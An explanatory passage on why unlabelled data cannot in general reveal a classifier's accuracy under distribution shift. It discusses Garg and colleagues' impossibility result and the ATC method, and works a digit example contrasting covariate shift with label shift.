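### What unlabelled data can't reveal

All methods that work without new labels assume something about how the data in use differ from the training data. Garg and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Suppose a developer knows exactly how often each image occurs with each label in training, and how often each image occurs in use. The developer can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if this knowledge and the developer's assumptions together determine how likely each label is for each image in use.

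If only one relationship between images and labels is possible, the developer can calculate how likely each output is to be right and take the average. If two are possible, they must differ on some images, and some classifier will be more accurate under one than under the other. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate of that classifier's accuracy, and at least one estimate is wrong. Estimating accuracy in general is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier, since both require knowing which label goes with which image.

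This doesn't need anything as odd as a label swap. Take a classifier that calls a digit 7 if it has a top bar and 1 if it doesn't. In training, half of the digits are 7s, 60% of the 7s have a bar, and so do 10% of the 1s. The classifier's accuracy is 75%, and 35% of the images have a bar. In use, 50% have a bar. There are at least two explanations:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Accuracy in use |
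|---|---|---|
| People draw more bars | A digit with a bar is as likely to be a 7 as before | 77% |
| People write more 7s, now 80% of digits | 60% of 7s and 10% of 1s have a bar | 66% |

Researchers call the first case covariate shift and the second label shift. A developer who knows which one has occurred can handle it. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves, and show that a method that is right about one kind of shift must be wrong about the other. The same limit applies to their own method, ATC. Its estimate stays the same after a swap of 2 and 7 because the confidence scores don't change.

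Input forms partly overcome this limit because they add a fact about use that the images don't contain. A swap between two digits on the same form, such as 6 and 8, still goes undetected until someone labels a few digits.
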